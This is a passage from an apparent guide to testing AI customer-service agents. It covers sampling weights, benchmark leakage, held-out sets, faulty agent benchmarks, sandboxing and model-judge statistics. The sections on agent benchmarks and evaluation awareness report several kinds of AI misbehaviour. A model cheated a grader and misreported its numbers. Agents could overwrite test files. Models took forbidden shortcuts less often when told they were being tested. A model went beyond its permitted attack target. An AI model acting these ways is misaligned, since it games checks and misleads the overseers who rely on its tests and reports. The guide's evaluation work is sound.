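Suppose refunds make up 10% of the shop's conversations but half of its 1,000 test items. The results might look like this, with B's figures included only as an illustration:

| | Refunds (500 items) | Everything else (500 items) | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct resolution | 64% | 84% | 74% | 82% |
| B: correct resolution | 76% | 83% | 79.5% | 82.3% |
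| A: wrong money | 18.2% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 2% |

The weighted average multiplies each group's rate by that group's share of real conversations and adds up the results:

overall rate = 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 84% = 82%

The simple average understates A's success rate by eight points and makes wrong promises of money look more than four times as common as they are. It also exaggerates B's advantage over A. Customers as a whole would see an improvement of only 0.3 points, rather than the 5.5 points the simple average shows, because B's large gain is confined to a tenth of conversations.

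The shop can reuse the group results when its mix of customers changes. If refunds rise to 25% of conversations after Christmas, A's expected success rate falls to 79% (0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 84%), provided the conversations within each group stay much the same.

Oversampling makes some estimates more precise and others less so. If W is a group's share of real use, p its rate and n its number of items, then

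standard error = √(sum over groups of W² × p(1 − p)/n)

This sample gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points for A's overall success rate, compared with 1.2 for a random sample of 1,000. But for the rate of wrong-money errors, it gives 0.25 points instead of 0.44, and a random sample would need about 3,200 items to match that. The 0.25 figure is rough because it depends partly on a single failure among the 500 other items, which counts nine times as much as a failure on a refund item.

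### Leakage of test items into training

A well-chosen sample can still give a false result if the model saw the answers during training. This is called leakage or contamination, and it inflates the score because the model may recall answers it could not have worked out.

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 and stopped reporting in February 2026. It has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. The model then writes a fix, which has to pass tests it can't see.

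To make the problems fair, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates before it chose the 500. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82. Some tests were too narrow. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so correct fixes that used another name failed. Other tests were too broad. One set covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

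Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in guessing what the tests required.

Leakage made it easier to guess requirements that the problem descriptions didn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes, that this parameter had probably appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

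To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for every problem. GPT-5 then questioned three models, one from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. A model judge rated how much new detail each answer contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the details away in its questions. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

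This method can show that a model has seen an item but can't rule it out, since training on an answer may help even if the model can't recite it. It also doesn't measure how much the leak raised the model's score, which testers can estimate roughly by comparing scores on old items and on equally difficult new ones.

There are three main defences:

- **Private items.** A tester can keep the questions, the answers or both unpublished. For items that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find the files and exclude them from training data.
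- **Dated items.** A tester can use material that is newer than the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a security test built from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, because exposure to older ones might have affected the results. Such items lose their advantage when a later model trains on newer data.
- **Replacement.** A tester can retire items that have leaked or become too easy. The current model then has to take the new test as well, because its old score is no longer comparable.

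OpenAI switched to another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, while it worked on private ones. Its probes found leakage there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

The shop has an advantage because its conversations have never been public. It should check whether the contract lets the supplier train on the text the shop sends, and keep the answer key on its own computers.

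### Why the final test needs separate items

Even if nothing leaks, the shop's staff can inflate a score by picking the best of several versions. Suppose they try ten versions of the assistant's instructions on the same 250 items, and every version has a true success rate of 82%. Each score has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the errors of the ten versions were unrelated, the best version would score about 86% by luck, above the shop's 85% requirement. In practice the versions would fail on many of the same items, so the effect would be smaller, but the best version's score would still be too high on average.

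The shop therefore needs two sets of items. Staff can run the development set as often as they like while they adjust the system. They run the final set, also called the held-out set, only once, after they have finished adjusting. If someone rewrites the instructions to fix failures in the final set, that set becomes part of the development set, and staff need new items for the next decision.

A random split should keep related items together. If a customer wrote three times about one lost parcel, all three conversations should go into the same set. Otherwise, the final test may contain near-copies of problems that staff have already fixed. Taking the final set from more recent weeks is safer and also gives some evidence about whether the changes work on new requests.

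OpenAI used a similar separation in its jailbreak tests of Astra. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that had not produced any of Astra's training data. A high refusal rate on those prompts is better evidence that Astra resists jailbreaks in general than a high rate on the kinds of attacks it was trained on.

### Fixing and recording the settings

The same model can get different scores on the same items if the settings change. Each run's record should include the exact model version, the instructions, the tools, the limits on time and tokens, the number of attempts, and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Several published results show how easy it is to get these details wrong.

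- **Which model replied.** *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a difficulty with testing Anthropic's Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a safety filter sent some prompts to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The coding app recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers who looked only at the answers would have credited them to the wrong model.
- **Reasoning effort.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 first stated that the model had done best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. A correction two days later changed this to high effort, so the highest setting isn't always the best one.
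- **Surrounding software.** Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its test software in February 2026. Comparing a score from before the upgrade with one from after it would mix up the model with the software.
- **Plain mistakes.** OpenAI revised Astra's results on a set of health tests 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

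The shop also needs rules for runs that go wrong. If B takes so long that a customer would have left, or hits a token limit that the real product also has, the run should count as a failure. If the shop's test server crashes, staff should repeat the run without first checking whether the partial answer was good.

Whether the models being compared should have the same settings depends on the question the experiment is meant to answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to score all models by the same criteria, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. If a prompt works badly with one model, the result reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

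The shop plans to keep the instructions that staff wrote for A, so the results may understate what B could do after a few days' work. To measure that, the shop should tune the system for each model and then compare the tuned versions.

Tuning is fair only if both models get a similar amount. The shop could allow two days of staff time per model, use only development items, and record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The same setting can also affect models differently. "High" reasoning effort may produce three times as much text from one model as from another, so it makes more sense to set the same limits on cost and waiting time per conversation for both, and use each model's best setting within those limits.

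### Faults in tests of agents

The assistant is an agent, meaning that it can take actions as well as write replies. A test of an agent needs a working environment, here with orders to look up and refunds to start, and a grader that can tell whether the task was done. Either can be faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass without the ability under test, or fail despite having it. Seven had graders whose verdicts did not reliably match success. These are some of the worst cases:

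| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible by design, and the grader checks only that the agent changed nothing | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the input but never its shape or layout in memory | Too high by about 31 points |
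| OSWorld, tasks in a web browser | Real websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | Too low by 28 points for one leading agent |

The τ-bench result is the most relevant to the shop. A typical impossible request was to change a ticket whose terms didn't allow changes. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does an empty reply. The agent that did nothing scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time, scored 35%. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested refund requests made after the deadline and checked only that no refund went out. It also has to check that the assistant looked up the order and told the customer why she couldn't have a refund.

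These faults may have been fixed since 2025, but the checks that reveal them apply to any new test. Before testing A or B, the shop can run a dummy assistant that always sends an empty reply and should therefore fail every item. A staff member can also work through each task with the assistant's tools to confirm that a correct solution exists and that the grader accepts it.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking at odd results in a trial run. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible. If they succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack. They were supposed to make a web application contact a certain server, but they could contact it directly. Closing that route cut success rates by 10%.

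Somebody then has to read the transcripts, including the tool calls, because the final messages can be wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs in which a grader correctly accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported, but its explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be at fault until someone looked more closely.

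### When a model recognises a test

Even a test without these faults can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Researchers measure it in several ways, which don't all measure the same thing.

One way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it transcripts of both and ask which are which. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. That study tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best result was 0.83 overall,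 and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

Li and colleagues built a newer set of 746 transcripts and tested 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Scores also depended on how the question was worded. A fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, understated other models' scores by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose the best questions for each model. The source of the real transcripts also affected the results, because every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude models to be real use more often than those written by GPT or Gemini models. A careless mix of transcripts could therefore change the ranking.

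A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit. A second method is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. This gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A third method is to check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this distinction in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each.

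A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance, and another study that found little effect when models mentioned being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

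Results from November 2026 are more worrying. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the findings tentative. The line was also more obvious than the clues in most tests. But the drop is large, and it would make a model look safer than it is.

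Developers have raised the same concern in their own reports. In 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, for its Haiku 4.5 model. The company explained that the model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more recent analysis by the company of the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

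Very low failure rates are hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. This could be a real improvement, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects to a similar result on the grounds that in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

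A little arithmetic shows how far a test could mislead the shop. If a model recognises a share q of the test items, then

measured failure rate = q × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose B would wrongly promise money in 4% of real conversations, but recognises half the test items as tests and makes no such promises there. The test would show a rate of 2%, which is within the shop's limit of 2.5%. Recognising a test can't give a model an ability it lacks, so the danger is greatest when testing for tendencies, such as offering money to calm an angry customer. The test can also overstate the rate, since a model may take risks because it detects that the customers aren't real.

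The shop can make the test harder to recognise by replaying real conversations and by removing obvious clues, such as customers who are all called Jane Doe or who write with perfect grammar. It can also run the same items with and without a line that announces a test. If B's results change, its offline scores are a poor guide to how it will behave with customers. Unchanged results are only mildly reassuring, because B may have recognised the test both times.

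### Keeping tests away from the real world

An agent under test can also do real damage. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing reached a real software project. In September, Anthropic said it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models as low instead of very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident of its own. Its safeguards for Astra include stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run.

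The shop's risks are smaller, but its assistant can pay out money. If the test uses the live order system, 500 refund items could produce hundreds of real refunds. The shop should give the assistant a copy of the database, a payment service in test mode and an email tool that delivers nothing. It should block all other network access and use passwords that don't work on the live systems. It should keep the answer key and the grader's files outside the test environment so that the assistant can't read or change them. Before each item, the software should restore the database to its starting state so that a refund in one test doesn't change the right answer in the next.

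Isolation can make a test easier to recognise, especially if the copied database contains only three orders and a product called "Test Item". The shop can reduce that problem by filling the database with thousands of realistic orders and replacing the customers' names and addresses with plausible made-up ones.

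## Scoring outputs with code, people and model judges

After A and B have answered the same items, the shop has to score each conversation. It can use code, people or other language models, and most tests need a mixture. At Airbnb, Girme and colleagues run code first because it is fast and cheap, then use model judges for qualities such as tone, and keep people for high-stakes cases and for checking the model judges.

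Code is the best choice when a rule can settle the question. To test whether an assistant creates a contact when asked, *AI Evals* suggests searching the database for exactly one record with the right details. Such a check needs no human labels. A model judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly upkeep, so the guide reserves judges for faults that persist after the team has fixed the instructions. The shop might divide the work like this:

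| What the shop checks | Scorer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The refund went to the right customer and for the right sum | Code | The database holds the answer |
| The assistant kept to a correct answer when a customer wrongly objected | Model judge | The wording varies, and there are many conversations |
| The reply promised money that the policy doesn't allow | Model judge, with staff reading every flagged reply | The wording varies, and mistakes are expensive |
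| A disputed case deserved a refund | Experienced staff | The policy needs interpreting |

### Pass or fail, grades and preferences

Pass/fail verdicts are the easiest kind to connect to a decision because the shop's requirements are rates, such as at least 85% correct resolutions. But they don't record how serious an error is, so a reply that gets the deadline wrong by a day and one that invents a refund both simply fail.

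A scale from 1 to 5 keeps some of that information, but raters may not agree on what separates a 3 from a 4. *AI Evals* recommends pass/fail for this reason and because raters tend to choose a middle score when they are unsure. If raters use a scale consistently, the extra levels can make a small improvement easier to detect, so the guide's claim that scales need larger samples to detect a difference is not always true. A good compromise is to split a quality into several pass/fail checks, such as whether a reply includes each of five expected facts.

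In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees both replies and picks the better one. This can reveal differences too small to change a pass/fail score. But the result is a win rate, which doesn't show whether either model's replies are good enough. B could win 70% of comparisons while both models break the returns policy. The shop therefore uses pass/fail scores for its decision and side-by-side comparisons to see how the models differ.

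### Rating by people

Raters need written instructions that define a pass and a fail, include borderline examples, and say what to do if the order record is missing. Raters should not know which model wrote a reply, since staff who have heard that B is the new model may expect it to be better. The shop should also shuffle A's and B's conversations together. If raters scored all of A's on Monday and all of B's on Friday, a change in their mood or strictness would look like a difference between the models. In side-by-side comparisons, the software should randomize which reply appears first.

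Two people should score some of the same conversations independently, to test whether the instructions produce consistent verdicts. Here are invented results for 100 conversations:

| | Second rater: pass | Second rater: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: pass | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| First rater: fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The raters agree on 85 of the 100, but they would often agree by luck because both pass most conversations. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of conversations and both would fail 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, so they would agree on 71%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

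kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

The raters' agreement here is about halfway between chance and perfect, which is much less impressive than 85%. Of the 25 items that at least one rater marked as a failure, both marked only ten. Kappa also depends on how common failures are, so comparing kappas from different sets of items is risky.

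Low agreement often means the rubric is vague. If one rater fails every reply that omits the returns deadline and the other doesn't, a sentence in the rubric on whether replies must include the deadline will resolve the disagreement. *AI Evals* recommends that raters score alone, discuss the cases where they disagree, add a rule or example for each, and then rescore the affected cases. Girme and colleagues tell teams to resolve disagreements between experts before automating anything, since a judge can't match a standard the experts don't share.

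Some disagreement remains even with a clear rubric because people see the same case differently. The ChaosNLI dataset has 100 people's answers to each of several thousand questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether the second follows from the first. In a sample of 1,000 questions from one part of the dataset, at least 80% of people gave the same answer on only 179. People may disagree in the same way about whether an apology from the shop sounds sincere. A manager can decide what the policy means, but on matters of taste, reporting the split is more honest than treating the minority as mistaken.

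### Building a model judge

Building a model judge that deserves any confidence takes five steps:

1. Write a rubric for one kind of fault. Both Airbnb and *AI Evals* advise against a single judge that looks for everything. The judge should see only the parts of the conversation it needs, because irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse.
2. Have an expert label 100 to 200 examples by hand, including plenty of failures.
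3. Put 10% to 20% of the examples aside for use in the judge's instructions, and tune the judge on another 40% to 45%. In a simplified example from Airbnb, a judge agreed with the expert on 78% of cases because it was failing accurate paraphrases. A clearer rubric and more examples raised agreement to 88%.
4. Test the finished judge once on the remaining examples, which should include 30 to 50 passes and as many failures.
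5. Repeat the test when the judge or the candidate changes. A new judge makes different mistakes, and a new candidate may write in a style that the old judge handles badly.

The fourth step should produce the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good replies it passes. (Some papers define "positive" as a correct answer, which swaps the two.) Suppose the shop builds a judge to find replies with claims that the policy and order record don't support. In the test, it flags 34 of 40 bad replies and passes 38 of 40 good ones, so its sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.95.

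Raw agreement can't replace these figures. If 9% of replies are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with the staff 91% of the time but catches none of the bad replies. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons that people had already scored. Raw agreement with those scores was between 79% and 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the raw figure left out comparisons that people had called a tie. If the three verdicts, including ties, were equally common, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of nearly 0.8.

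The same study gives the shop a good reason to test a judge on its own conversations instead of choosing one from a ranking, because a judge's rank can depend on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 on those comparisons but twentieth on a benchmark of objectively correct answers.

### Position, length and self-preference

Model judges can also show position bias, preferring a reply because of where it appears rather than how good it is. The simplest test is to show a judge the same pair twice with the order reversed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for four judges and summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favoured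 the summary next to the article, whether that summary came first or last. Adding an "equal" option and asking the judge to assess each criterion before deciding reduced order-related disagreements by 44% to 65%.

Position bias varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues measured how far a reply's chance of winning in a given position departed from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. The bias can also vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4 points in that study, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly preferred the second of two summaries. In 908 pairs where order affected its verdict, Haiku picked whichever summary was shown second both times in 794 and whichever was shown first both times in one.

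The evidence on length bias is mixed. In the newspaper study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one still won 57%, although the typical gap was only about one word. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). The studies used different tasks and prompts, and a longer summary may be better if it includes more facts. The shop can check its own judge by adding polite filler to good replies and seeing whether the verdicts change.

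Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output, and it is hard to measure because a strong model's output may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a judge picks its own inferior answers more often than equally inferior ones from a similar model. Zarei and colleagues included one model as both writer and judge, and found no overall self-preference compared with the other judges. But earlier research summarised in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges can favour models from their own family, even when they score against a rubric.

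Practitioners disagree about whether a model should judge its own outputs. Airbnb uses a different model as the judge, while *AI Evals* says the same model is usually fine for a narrow pass/fail task if it matches human labels. That advice is reasonable for a product with one model. But when the shop compares A with B, a judge from B's family could bias the result, so a judge related to neither is safer.

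Running a judge repeatedly won't reveal these biases. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time Norman and colleagues ran it, yet had a position gap of 12.5 points. Setting the judge's temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 48 wordings of the same judging instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated disagreement between repeated runs, but made the verdicts nearly five times as dependent on the wording, by the paper's measure.

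### Correcting for an imperfect judge

When the shop runs its judge on 1,000 new conversations, the judge flags 120 of them, or 12%. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the judge has also missed some bad replies. The flagged rate combines real failures that the judge caught with good replies that it wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

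Multiplying out the last part and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, that is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.80, or 8.75%. Of the 120 flags, about 74 are real failures and 46 are false alarms, and the judge missed about 13 failures. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening.

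False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If 2% of replies wrongly promised money, a judge with the same error rates would flag 6.6% of replies, and about three-quarters of those flags would be wrong, so the shop has staff read every flagged promise. Staff also need to read some unflagged replies to find the failures the judge misses.

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a small sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval. With r for the corrected rate, f for the flagged rate, n for the number of new conversations, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled bad and good replies, the approximate standard error is

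√(f(1 − f)/n + r² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, only the first term would remain, giving a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% interval from 6.2% to 11.3%. With 40 bad and 40 good labelled replies, the standard error is 4.2 points and the interval runs from 0.6% to 16.9%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because the shop estimated the false-alarm rate from two mistakes. Scoring another 10,000 conversations with the judge would barely narrow the interval, but labelling more good replies would help. The method of Lee and colleagues implies that 65 of the 80 labels should have gone to good replies, although the even split in *AI Evals* is better for learning how the judge fails.

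A human-only estimate may be just as good. If the staff labelled 80 randomly chosen conversations and ignored the judge, the standard error would be 3.2 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better, given the same number of random labels and unlimited conversations for the judge to score:

(r × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − r) × specificity(1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² < r(1 − r)

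The shop's judge narrowly fails the condition, with 0.085 on the left and 0.080 on the right. It would pass with a specificity of 0.97. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbots, and none met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

It is also possible to combine the two sources. In a method called PPI++, the shop starts with the failure rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it by how unusual the judge considers that sample:

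estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on new conversations − judge's rate in sample)

Here λ is a weight that falls towards zero when the judge is poor. Suppose people find failures in 10% of 80 conversations, while the judge flags 15% of the same 80 and 12% of the 1,000 new ones. The labelled sample seems to have been worse than usual, since the judge flagged more of it. With a weight of 0.56, the estimate is 10% − 0.56 × (15% − 12%), or 8.3%, and the standard error is about 2.3 points. This method needs the labelled sample to resemble the new conversations, whereas the sensitivity and specificity formula still works if failures are more common in one set, provided the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in both.

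### Certifying that failures are below a limit

Sometimes the shop only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that keeps the chance of certifying a bad model at about 5%. The test first calculates what share of replies the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit. If the shop will accept unsupported claims in up to 15% of replies, that share is 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 17%.

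If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the shop could certify the model at any flagged rate below 15.0%. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating those rates from 80 labels lowers the cut-off to 11.6%, so the observed 12% is too high. With 160 labelled good replies instead of 40, and the same error rates, the cut-off would be 13.6% and the model would pass.

The researchers tried the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. It kept the rate of false certifications near the intended level, and with a good judge it certified acceptable models more often than human labels alone did. Methods related to PPI++ usually did even better, though they give less information about the judge's mistakes. The test relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate when failures are very rare, so the test is poorly suited to the shop's 2.5% limit on wrong promises of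 money.

### When the judge treats A and B differently

A judge's errors cancel out in a comparison only when they don't depend on which model it is judging. Suppose A and B both make unsupported claims in 10% of replies, and the judge catches 85% of them for either model. But B writes more elaborately, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of its good replies, compared with 5% of A's.

The judge will flag 13% of A's replies and 17.5% of B's, so B looks 4.5 points worse. If the shop corrects both rates with the sensitivity and specificity it measured on A, it gets 10% for A and 15.6% for B. The correction divides the false difference by 0.80, which increases it to 5.6 points. With a weaker judge, the divisor is smaller and the false difference grows more.

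*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for guessing, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and the 95% interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true 4.8.

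Biology was an extreme case. On mathematics, the judge's errors differed less between the two models, which were almost tied, yet the raw verdicts still put Gemma 4.6 points behind with an interval that excluded zero. The shop should therefore have staff label replies from both A and B, without knowing which model wrote each one, and measure the judge's errors separately for each model. If the errors differ a lot, or the judge does badly on either model, people should score the comparison.

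### Why a panel of judges is not enough

Evaluators can use several model judges and take a majority vote. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how close real judges come to this. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 questions from each of three parts of ChaosNLI. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of replies with known winners.

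To measure how far the judges shared mistakes, Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair. A standard formula from survey research then converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

On the first set of questions, k was 9 and the average correlation 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Results on the other sets were similar:

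| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How two sentences relate (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two replies (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

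Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Judges from the same model family shared only slightly more errors than judges from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for judges that err independently. The one exception was an unstable method that helped on one task and hurt on another.

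The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers. Earlier work found that panels beat the average judge, which is compatible with these results. On questions that divide people, some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 questions with broad human agreement. The tasks all had short, fixed answers, so judges of long support conversations might share fewer or more mistakes.

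A panel can still make a result less dependent on one judge's habits, which matters for the error bars. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance in one safety benchmark. A panel can also help staff decide what to read. On Kohli's first set of questions, the nine-judge panel was right 63.1% of the time when the judges disagreed and 90.9% when they were unanimous. The shop could send its staff the split decisions and a random sample of the unanimous ones, since about one in eleven unanimous decisions was wrong.

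## Sample size, error bars and comparing two models

Once every conversation is scored, the shop can compare the two pass rates and estimate how much of the gap could be due to chance. The estimate depends on whether the claim is about only the items tested, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or about all similar items, which it calls generalized accuracy. Two models may clearly differ in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the gap might have been different on another set of items.

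### Estimating ability and difficulty together

NIST's preferred tool is a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. In its simplest form, it uses the same school-examination formula as the usual model of a capability, with *a* fixed at 1, so the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates their spread from the test results. Generalized accuracy is the chance of success averaged over that whole distribution instead of over the questions in the test.

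NIST tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, shows results for one of the benchmarks, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond. The mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, but its intervals were narrower. Averaging several runs of each question, without a mixed model, gave intervals with widths between those two. The mixed model's extra precision comes from extra assumptions, so its narrower intervals may be wrong if the real difficulties are very different from the assumed distribution.

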